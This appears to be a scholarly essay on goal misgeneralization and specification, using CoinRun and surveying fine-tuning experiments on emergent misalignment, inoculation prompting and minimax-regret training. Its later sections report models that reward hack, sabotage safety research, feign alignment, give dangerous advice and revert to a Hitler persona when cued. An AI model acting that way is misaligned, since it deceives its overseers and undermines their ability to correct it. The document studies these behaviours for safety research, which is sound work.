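However, a statistical model is a theory in Raymond Turner's sense, because the statistician changes the model if it disagrees with the data. A reward function is judged by whether it matches what the designer wants. "Misspecified" therefore means "false of the world" in statistics and "not what we wanted" in discussions of reward. The statistical usage shows that we can reasonably call a bad prior a misspecified part of a *model*, but not that the prior is part of the standard for the agent's goal.

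The comparison is still useful because it separates two faults that the phrase "bad inductive bias" runs together. The model class may exclude the intended policy, or it may contain the policy but rank it low. Let $p(g)$ be the prior probability of the intended goal $g$. If $p(g) = 0$, then

$$p(g \mid D) = 0 \quad \text{for all training data } D$$

and no choice of levels will help. An agent whose input images left out the coin would be in this position, and an agent whose images sometimes lose an object, like those in the original yellow-line maze, is partly in it.

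If $p(g)$ is small but positive, enough informative levels can still make the intended goal the more probable one.

CoinRun has the second fault, because the same kind of network generalized far better when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few of the training levels. The class must therefore contain a policy much closer to the intended one than the original agent's, but training on the original levels did not produce it.

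Enough data should outweigh a prior that ranks the right answer low, so statisticians often worry less about such a prior than about one that excludes the answer. But adding more of the original CoinRun levels would not help, because every coin is at the right-hand end, and "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit equally well. Statisticians would say that these data do not *identify* the goal, so the prior's influence does not fade however much of the same data they collect.

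The same network with the same biases did well on mixed levels, so the statistician could also reasonably blame an uninformative set of levels instead of a bad prior.

### Four conditions for saying that a designer specified a bias

A designer may use a bias to express a goal even if the bias is not a standard, as with the rescaled input. Before saying that the designer specified a bias in this looser sense, it seems fair to ask whether they caused it, chose it among alternatives, knew its effect on the system's goal and could have changed that effect.

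The two-feature model of CoinRun, which predicts reward from a coin input of 1 and a right-end input of 3, is simple enough to test these conditions on. In one version, the designer trains with Adam because it is the default. In another, the designer adds a regularizer, which is an extra term in the objective that favours some solutions over others. The regularizer could be ordinary weight decay, added to stop the model fitting noise. Or it could be a penalty on the right-end weight alone, added because the designer suspects that the right-hand end is a misleading clue. The objective is then

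$$(w_{\text{coin}} + 3\,w_{\text{end}} - 1)^2 + \lambda\, w_{\text{end}}^2$$

This is zero only when the coin weight is 1 and the right-end weight is 0, so for any positive $\lambda$, gradient descent with small enough steps produces a model that relies entirely on the coin. Weight decay penalizes both weights, and at a strength of 0.1 it left the model relying on the right end for about nine tenths of its output.

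| Condition | Adam as the default | Weight decay, added for accuracy | Penalty on the right-end weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chose it among alternatives | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Knew its effect on the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Could have changed that effect | Only by trial and error | Only by trial and error | Yes |

The condition about cause excludes almost nothing, because anyone who starts a training run causes its biases. The condition about choice can be met to different degrees. A designer who picked Adam after comparing it with plain gradient descent chose it more fully than one who left it as the default, though both could have used something else.

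Whether the designer knows how a choice will affect the goal separates the cases much better than whether the choice was deliberate. A designer who adds weight decay to improve accuracy does so deliberately, but knows no more about its effect on the goal than the designer who left Adam alone, because neither knows what the choice will do. A regularizer therefore counts as part of the specification only if the designer added it for a purpose that concerns the goal.

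The last condition requires the designer to know which replacement for Adam would help, not just to be able to replace it. With the right end recorded as 3, Adam gives the coin 0.25 of the output and plain gradient descent gives it 0.1, so replacing Adam with gradient descent makes the model rely less on the coin. With the right end recorded as 1/3, Adam gives the coin 0.75 and gradient descent gives it 0.9, so the same replacement makes the model rely more on the coin. A designer who doesn't know how the encoding and the optimizer interact can change how much the model relies on the coin, but can't control whether it relies on it more or less. A real agent has no single weight for the right-hand end that a designer could penalize, and how much developers can direct the result in a real agent is an empirical question.

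Two examples from Floridi and colleagues show why no one condition is enough. In 2008, an update to the game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one the operating system used to start up, and several thousand computers then failed to start. An engineer had chosen the name and could easily have chosen another, but presumably didn't know it would stop computers from starting. People would call this a design error, but hardly anyone would say the engineer specified the failures.

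Cars with combustion engines are the opposite case. Their engineers know that the cars pollute, but for a long time no comparable car without that effect was available. Floridi and colleagues therefore don't count pollution as a malfunction, although they expect that judgement to change as cleaner cars become available at a similar cost. They count an alternative only if it is comparably useful and available without extraordinary effort. It makes sense to read the fourth condition the same way. A developer who could have avoided a bad goal only by training a thousand networks and testing each of them could have changed the effect only in a technical sense.

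The penalty on the right-end weight meets all four conditions. Unlike a learning rate, it also gives every finished model a score, so the designer could use it as a standard by checking the right-end weight after training. That standard would apply to the weights, which in this tiny model happen to show directly what the model relies on.

A term can score every model without being part of the specification. Barrett and Dherin's hidden term, a penalty on steep slopes, does this, but they derived it to match the behaviour of gradient descent. If the two had disagreed, they would have had to change the term, so it was a theory. When they later added the penalty to the loss, the same formula became an instruction that the training program had to follow. Turner describes shifts like this one, in which an empirical claim "hardens" into a rule, a word he takes from Wittgenstein.

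### Training stories

Developers rarely write down which biases they are relying on. Hubinger proposed that they should, in what he calls a training story. It consists of a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the model the developer hopes to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training would produce that model instead of something else. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (not Raymond Turner) quotes this definition in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

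For CoinRun, the training goal might be a network that finds the coin in the image and steers towards it, wherever it is. In the rationale, the developer would have to explain why training wouldn't produce a network that runs to the right. They couldn't appeal to the rewards, which fit both networks equally well on the original levels. They would have to claim that this kind of network learns to pursue coins more readily than it learns to run right, and a reader would probably ask for evidence. With mixed levels, the developer could rely on the rewards instead.

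A training story is the clearest case of a developer taking responsibility for an inductive bias, since the developer names the bias and states what it should do. Even here, the bias isn't part of the standard. If the network runs past coins, the developer keeps the training goal and concludes that the rationale was false. In Raymond Turner's terms, the training goal is a specification and the rationale is a theory. Calling the failure a wrong prediction about training is more precise than calling it "misgeneralization" or "bad specification".

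It is less clear how much a developer needs to know about biases to produce good goals. One advocate of training stories compared alignment to raising children, and claimed that parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases well. A commenter objected that most children end up sharing their parents' values without much deliberate shaping. The commenter guessed that paying parents to raise children who love the piano would increase the share who do from about 3 percent to about 35 percent. On this view, deliberate effort works but accounts for little of what parents normally pass on. If this is right, parents cause their children's values but mostly fail the condition about knowledge. Another participant replied that AI developers, unlike parents, also control the machinery that does the learning. That control helps only if developers know how to use it.

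### Positions that reject or move the question

Alex Turner would reject the question as posed, because he denies that the reward function states the goal. He compares a loss or reward function to a chisel, which shapes a network's internal workings and doesn't need to look like the finished statue. He also thinks that writing an objective safe enough for a clever agent to maximize is harder than alignment itself. An agent that cares only about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans doesn't care about diamonds, and has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator.

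Alex Turner draws on a passage by Ngo that lists architectures, algorithms, environments and optimizers as tools for shaping what an agent wants, with the objective function as the most powerful of them. This gives the reward and the inductive biases the same status, as the wide reading does, but the wide reading counts both as parts of the specification, while Turner's view implies that neither is. His view also makes it less important for the reward to be correct. A small extra reward for jumping over a saw would misstate the goal "get the coin", but it might well help produce an agent that gets coins.

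One function can still be both a tool for training an agent and a standard for judging it, as CoinRun's reward was. Alex Turner also needs some standard, since he wants agents that make diamonds and would count an agent that made toasters as a failure. He can correctly answer that the rule for judging an agent need not be the rule for training it, and this is probably good advice. But CoinRun used the same rule for both, so it makes sense to ask whether that rule expressed what the designer wanted.

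Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objects that the word "misgeneralization" mixes up two problems. An AI system might pursue a slightly wrong concept of happiness that matches ours in training but diverges in extreme cases, in which case the developer has to correct the concept. Or it might have a mixture of goals that have nothing to do with happiness and only balance out in training to look as if they did, in which case the developer has to get the system to care about one concept at all. Soares thinks the word is misleading for both problems, but more so for the second. Primates had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so when they became intelligent enough to invent condoms, they weren't extending that concept in the wrong way.

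One participant in the discussion of his argument added that "misgeneralization" suggests there is a natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" for a result that someone simply dislikes. This matters to the search for a standard because, if the training data fit two goals equally well, nothing in the data makes either way of generalizing correct.

Defenders of the term replied that it describes behaviour, not what the network represents internally. Another participant pointed out that programmers routinely say their software "did the wrong thing", meaning wrong by the specification or by the idea in their heads. This answers the worry about a natural generalization, because "mis-" then refers to what the designer wanted, but it leaves Soares's point that the two problems need different repairs. A behavioural definition doesn't distinguish an agent with a wrong concept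 from one with a mixture of goals, and the maze network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner may well have had such a mixture.

One of Langosco's co-authors, who also joined that discussion, defended their paper's definition as no worse than the alternatives but conceded that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is generally "sketchy". This matters because the narrow reading relies on the extended reward as its standard on test levels.

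Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found that the word has no single generally agreed meaning in computing that stands up to close scrutiny, only a variety of overlapping ones, so usage doesn't settle which design choices count. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* makes the most practical proposal, which is to divide responsibilities explicitly between the reward function and the training process. For CoinRun, a team could agree that the reward function must reward collecting coins and nothing else, and that whoever chooses the levels and the network must make sure the agent learns to pursue coins in new places. If the agent then ran past a coin, the team would know where to look for the fault.

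A commenter on the proposal distinguished two meanings of "outer alignment". It can name a type of threat, in which bad rewards lead to disaster, or one half of a plan for avoiding disaster, though solving the problem does not always require that plan. The commenter argued that, as part of a plan, the reward only has to work for the particular system and its abilities, not for every system one could imagine. This makes a suitable reward easier to design, but anyone who changes the network may have to check the reward again.

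Stipulating responsibilities doesn't make anyone able to meet them. A team can assign generalization to the choice of network, but if nobody knows which networks learn to pursue coins, the person responsible can't do the job. A team that assigns responsibilities only after a failure can also put the blame wherever it likes. The proposal works best when the team agrees on responsibilities before training and gives each one to someone who can control the result. For inductive biases, that control depends on the fourth condition.

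## How far developers can choose what a model generalizes to

Experimenters can test how much control developers have over generalization by keeping the reward or the demonstrated answers fixed, changing something else about training, and checking whether the model generalizes as intended. The more reliably such changes produce the intended generalization, the more plausible the wide reading becomes, because developers can then predict how a design choice will affect the model's goal.

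Most recent experiments of this kind use large language models instead of game-playing agents. Developers first train such a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then on a much smaller dataset (fine-tuning). Many of the experiments test ways to prevent the same side effect of fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) defines this effect, called emergent misalignment, as worse behaviour elsewhere that results from training on narrow bad behaviour.

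Like CoinRun's levels, the insecure-code training data fit more than one goal. The answers are consistent with both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be malicious," and the model learned something closer to the second. This isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralization, though, because the training answers were bad to begin with.

Emergent misalignment can also occur when no training answer is harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some in models fine-tuned to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not in models fine-tuned to express popular ones.

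One control experiment by Betley and colleagues is a simple test of whether developers can choose what a model generalizes to. They kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained this way did not show broad misalignment on the original evaluation questions. The answers were the same in both datasets, so the difference must have come from the users' messages.

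### Changing the learner

The case for the wide reading would be stronger if developers could prevent emergent misalignment by changing how the model learns from the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this for one narrow fine-tuning task in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule, hoping training would reach a different solution that fitted the data about as well, but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

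They had more success predicting how aligned the model's answers to the evaluation questions would be after the narrow fine-tuning, using its internal activations on those questions from before it. This suggests that the outcome depends a lot on what the model is like when fine-tuning starts. They searched on only one task, so some schedule might still work, but the result gives a developer little reason to treat the schedule as a way to choose a goal.

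A more direct approach is to change the features the model can use while it learns. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen concepts from the model's activations during training. This is like deleting the right-end input from the two-feature model of CoinRun. Chen and colleagues (2025) did almost the opposite and pushed the activations towards the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model would not need to learn it.

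These methods are probably the best candidates for specifying a goal through the learner. A developer who removes a concept can say beforehand which generalization they want to rule out. But they have to find the right feature inside the network and check that removing it does what they expect.

Changing activations after training is easier to try, but it acts on a model that has already generalized. In the tests reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the model towards honesty partly repaired the behaviour, lowering the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method.

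### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a much simpler method, and the best studied. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training.

In their clearest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers to maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and used them in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model instead learned to reply in English, often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals, it learned to reply in Spanish with normal capitalization. One added sentence thus determined which of the two habits generalized, and the experimenters could predict which.

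This control over what the model learned was imperfect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also partly kept it from learning to write in capital letters, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. This didn't happen with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Their explanation for the main result is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. A toy model with two weights shows how this could work. One weight is active in every conversation and the other only when the instruction is present, and the sum is the model's tendency to answer in Spanish, which training raises to 1. Without the instruction, the always-active weight has to rise from 0 to 1, and the model speaks Spanish to everyone. Suppose instead that the instruction is present and already contributes 0.9, because the model follows instructions. The remaining error is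 only 0.1, and gradient descent divides it equally, so the weights end at

$$(w_{\text{always}},\ w_{\text{instruction}}) = (0.05,\ 0.95)$$

With the instruction removed, the tendency to speak Spanish is 0.05. If the instruction had contributed only 0.5 at the start, the tendency would be 0.25.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, although the model had learned about her in the same way. The method therefore seems to work through associations the model already has, but it is hard to predict how well a given association will work.

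The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings, including the one with unpopular tastes. A placebo worded much like a successful instruction, but without mentioning the bad behaviour, did not help. Small differences in wording also mattered, as instructions that mentioned malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, while those that mentioned only being evil reduced it somewhat less.

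### Correct answers with a misleading pattern

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, report the experiment closest to CoinRun. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only reviews in which those that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0, 1 or 2. The scores were correct, as the rewards in CoinRun were. A model that had learned to look for ambiance did badly on test reviews with the pattern reversed.

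The experimenters then trained on the same reviews and scores with an added instruction that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. With the best wording, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost because of the misleading pattern. Instructions about another category, such as food, did much worse, so the benefit came from describing the actual pattern.

In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user's proposed solution was always correct. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Inoculation reduced this, but the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". A developer probably could not have predicted that difference.

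Wichers and colleagues offer a partial solution by choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. Across four cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it inoculated the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. We would expect a positive correlation from the toy model. In a fifth case, none of their instructions got the Qwen 2 base model to cheat on coding tests before training, but some still inoculated it well, which the toy model doesn't explain.

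With these methods, a developer can usually state the wanted generalization beforehand but has to find the wording by trial and error. They must also know the unwanted behaviour before training, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. A CoinRun designer who knew that the agent might run to the right could just move some of the coins. Inoculation is more useful when the developer knows about a misleading pattern but can't easily collect examples that break it.

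### The same reward in reinforcement learning

The experiments above used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives rewards for them, which is closer to the setting in which researchers defined goal misgeneralization.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks with loopholes. The models learned to reward hack, passing the tests without solving the problems, and then sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the most reliable remedy was an instruction that presented reward hacking as acceptable during training. Models trained with it still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

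Replications have given mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, but Jose and Stastny did find one. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to hack to pass. They ran each condition five times and always rewarded passing the tests. Models trained with instructions that called hacking aligned behaviour scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Without those instructions, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack.

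*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a narrower result for two smaller Qwen models. When the experimenters added a sentence in training that hinted at the loophole, both models exploited it nearly 100 percent of the time. The models almost stopped once the experimenters removed the sentence.

In these experiments, an instruction can change the rewards a model receives even when the reward function is fixed, because it can change which solutions the model tries. Jose and Stastny note that such an instruction can speed up reward hacking. The instruction therefore affects both the actions and rewards the model learns from and how the model generalizes from them.

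A related idea is to tell the model during training how strict the evaluation is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this with labels. The aim is for a model trained under weak evaluation to behave well when the label describes a stronger one. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

### The behaviour that comes back

Dubiński and colleagues showed that several apparent successes were partly due to how researchers tested the models. Dubiński's team took models that looked aligned on the usual questions and asked them the same questions, adding cues that resembled the training data.

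| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was wording similar to the teaching requests in the training data, and it hardly affected GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had found that a legitimate request prevents emergent misalignment, but the last row shows that, at least for GPT-4.1, it mostly moved the misalignment into conversations that resembled the training ones.

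Inoculation prompting has the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that makes a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when it sees an unusual formatting request. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the models were tested without the instruction. But when the instruction was restored, those models called themselves Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation and tested without an instruction.

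The toy model predicts that the behaviour will return with the instruction, because most of the weight went there. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often brought the persona back, which the toy model does not predict. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the persona's rate of return was 0 percent in some training runs and as high as 90 percent in others. When the experimenters used a different inoculation instruction, about answering personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century figure might, the persona returned only with very similar wording.

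More realistic training helped somewhat. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the inoculation instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers instead of 21.6, and milder variants of the instruction brought out none. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The size of the problem also depends on the model and data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) closely repeated one of the Qwen3-32B experiments and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 with harmless cues, close to the original's low rate.

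Researchers can now partly predict which cues will matter. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a cue brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicts a cue's strength better than similarity in wording does. Because it has to be measured on a model, it is more useful for detecting the problem than for designing around it.

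*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to set a clearer boundary by tying the unwanted behaviour to an invented word. Every cue containing the word increased misalignment. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still triggered the behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further training stage that aims to stop the old instruction from acting as a trigger by teaching the model to respond as it would if the instruction were absent.

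The developers in these experiments wanted the model to misbehave only when asked, or not at all. But they had not described the conditions under which it misbehaved, and could find them only by testing. This weakens the case for calling inoculation a specification of the model's goal, even though it can greatly reduce misalignment in ordinary use.

### Changing the training situations instead

Inoculation requires the developer to name the unwanted behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead changes only which levels an agent trains on, without assuming that the developer knows the proxy goal.

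Ordinary training aims for a high average reward. Suppose that the best possible score on every level is 1, and that going to the corner instead of the cheese costs reward on only 1 percent of the levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it might well stop at this agent. The alternative is to minimize the agent's regret (its shortfall) on the worst level:

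$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is policy $\pi$'s expected reward on it. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent does worst, so going to the corner no longer looks nearly optimal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that any policy within a small $\varepsilon$ of this objective's optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of the levels.

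The experiments used three small maze games, with the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm for every method. In two of the games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless the proxy and the intended goal differed in at least about 10 percent of levels. In the third game, the threshold was about 1 percent. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when the two differed in only 1 percent of levels.

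This success is evidence that developers can choose how a model generalizes by changing its data, not by changing its inductive biases. The experimenters gave the network more levels on which going to the corner earned less, as earlier researchers had done by varying the coin's position by hand. They did not build in a stronger inclination to pursue cheese. The proof covers every nearly optimal policy, so the result holds whichever of those policies the inductive biases favour. The paper states that it does not model inductive bias.

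The developer specifies the wanted generalization only through the reward function, which applies to every level the adversary can choose. The reward function therefore has to be correct on unusual levels too, which the paper assumes. The method also needs some informative levels. When these were too rare, the adversary could not find enough of them, although a version that could create them by editing other levels worked even when there were none at the start. In a game with keys and chests, one of the regret-based methods did worse than choosing levels at random because it estimated regret badly.

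### Changing the starting point

A developer can also change the model before the training that causes it to misgeneralize, as when the two-feature model started with some weight already on the coin feature. For a language model, the developer can do this by choosing what data to train it on first.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1 percent of the training text, reduced that rate to 9 percent. Removing most discussion of AI reduced it only to 31 percent, and adding text about misaligned AI raised it to 51 percent.

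The added documents covered situations like those in the test, so the results on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents are more informative. On those questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. However, two-option questions are a crude measure, and 45 percent is close to what a model would get by guessing.

The difference persisted after both models received the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding those documents lowered scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

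Tice and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of this effect, but they were less able to predict how the starting point would interact with later training. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI was worse than the ordinary one before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so they could not repeat runs with different seeds, and few developers could afford to find a good starting point by trial and error.

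Jose and Stastny's main experiment tested whether a better starting point could replace inoculation. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates, spoke well of reward hacking and approved of its own hacks. When it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

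A second set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Learning to hack did not normally affect how often the model gave consequentialist reasons, but when the model had first been trained on these documents, learning to hack made it give such reasons much more often, as the experimenters wanted. Li and colleagues (2026) had similarly linked a preference for certain cheeses to pro-American values, so that training a model in one trait brought out the other.

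Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but cannot easily override an old one. They add that this distinction simplifies several factors, and that they tested only one model and one set of tasks. The documents appeared to work in both cases, which is worrying for developers because asking the model about its beliefs would not have revealed which set of documents would steer later training as intended.

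### When data become a bias

These last experiments make it hard to say where data end and inductive bias begins. In Bayesian terms, if a model learns first from pretraining data $D_1$ and then from fine-tuning data $D_2$, the two sets being independent given the goal,

$$\log p(g \mid D_1, D_2) = \log p(D_2 \mid g) + \underbrace{\log p(D_1 \mid g) + \log p(g)}_{\text{prior for fine-tuning}} + \text{constant}$$

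The documents in $D_1$ are evidence during pretraining and part of the prior during fine-tuning. For the team that fine-tunes the model, an article in $D_1$ about a well-behaved AI is therefore a source of inductive bias.

The formula gives the same answer whatever order the data arrive in, but order matters in real training. Tice and colleagues found a larger effect on the model before fine-tuning when they added their documents only in the final 1 percent of base training than when they spread ten times as many throughout. A developer who wants a particular prior therefore has to choose both the training data and when to introduce it.

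Writing documents makes it easier to choose a bias deliberately, because it is more like stating a goal than picking a learning rate is. It also divides responsibility differently. Jose and Stastny chose their documents, instructions and reward, but they started from a model trained by Meta that already seemed to associate reward hacking with misalignment. They knew about that association and tried to change it, so they came close to meeting the conditions for having specified a bias, but the documents did not give them enough control to meet the last one.

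## How CoinRun and other cases are classified under each definition

Whether CoinRun counts as a specification failure depends on which of the designer's choices we check for a mistake. The definitions discussed so far amount to five rules for doing this:

1. The reward rule: check the reward function in every situation that could arise, including those the system never met in training.
2. The feedback rule: check only the rewards or example answers that the system received in training.
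3. The coverage rule: check the reward function and the training situations together. They are at fault if training included too few situations in which pursuing the proxy goal costs reward.
4. The set-up rule: check everything the designer supplied, including the inductive biases. The set-up is at fault if the system ends up pursuing the wrong goal.
5. Ngo's test: ask how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure.

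The set-up rule is the wide reading. The coverage rule is similar to Wentworth's original definition but less strict. Under Wentworth's definition, a set of levels fails if even one top-scoring policy would behave badly later. Richard Ngo proposed the last test in *Outer vs inner misalignment*.

### CoinRun under the five rules

CoinRun's specification has no fault under the reward rule, because the reward function gives 10 for the coin wherever it lies and nothing for reaching the end of a level. It has no fault under the feedback rule either, because every reward the agent received was for getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization, which it defines as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. It defines misspecification as giving a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one.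 Training levels that all have the coin in the same place could arguably fit either definition.

On the coverage rule, the missing levels are the fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has a precise way to say which levels are missing. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. The level is "non-distinguishing" if

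$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on this level also achieves the intended goal as well as possible, so training on such a level gives the agent no reason to stop pursuing the proxy. This is true of all the original CoinRun training levels, but not of a level with its coin in the middle.

It is harder to say how many distinguishing levels are enough. The share that agents needed differed widely between games, and in one maze game much longer training slightly reduced the share needed. The right number therefore depends partly on the network and the training algorithm, so anyone applying the coverage rule can't completely ignore inductive biases.

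Under the set-up rule, the fault in CoinRun lies in the whole combination of reward, levels, network and optimizer, because together they produced an agent that runs past coins.

Ngo's test takes a little more work. If $T(r, D, b, s)$ is the policy that training produces from rewards $r$, data $D$, biases $b$ and seed $s$, and $G$ is the set of policies that behave well in deployment, one way to write the test is

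$$\min_{r'}\ \lVert r' - r \rVert_D \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(r', D, b, s) \in G$$

where $\lVert r' - r \rVert_D$ counts the training rewards that differ. If changing a few rewards would have prevented the failure, Ngo calls it an outer alignment failure. If strong inductive biases would have made it very difficult to prevent by changing rewards, he calls it an inner alignment failure. He suggests that researchers might measure this with techniques that trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples.

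Relabelling the rewards doesn't help in CoinRun, because the coin and the end of the level coincide in every training level. If the designer raises the reward for the coin to 100, the agent can collect the same 100 by running to the end. The same is true of the two-feature model, where gradient descent from zero found the weights (0.1, 0.3) for a target of 1. With any other target $y$, the weights are $(0.1y,\ 0.3y)$, so the coin still supplies a tenth of the output. A designer could stop the real agent from running past coins by rewarding it for standing still, but the agent still wouldn't learn to collect them.

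CoinRun is therefore an inner alignment failure on Ngo's test, but the test is a poor guide to why. Ngo associates this result with very strong biases towards misbehaviour, yet CoinRun's bias seems fairly weak, since a few mixed levels were enough to overcome it. The test varies only the rewards, so it can't distinguish a strong bias from a set of levels on which no reward could make a difference.

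Ngo also expects classifications to change as training methods improve. Rewards currently tend to depend on what a system does, but some speculative proposals would make them depend on the network's internal activations too. If this worked, a designer might reward the CoinRun agent only when it moved right *because of* the coin, and CoinRun would become an outer alignment failure. Ngo considers this an advantage of the test, because he thinks outer failures are easier to recognize and fix.

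### Keys, monsters and a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys in a maze and spends one on each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

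The reward and the feedback were both correct, and training lacked mazes with spare keys. But the proxy fits the training data less closely than in CoinRun. An agent that only picked up keys would have earned nothing, so the rewards did distinguish pure key collecting from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which works well when chests are plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and calls those mazes only "approximately" non-distinguishing.

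Relabelling might have helped here, since picking up a key and opening a chest are separate events in training. For example, the designer could have penalized the agent for carrying more than one key. Using every key would still have increased the agent's total reward in the training mazes, but it would have learned to use each key before fetching the next. That would probably have stopped it hoarding keys in the test mazes, though Langosco and colleagues report no such experiment. If the penalty worked, then under Ngo's test some of the failure would be due to the rewards, even though they contained no mistake.

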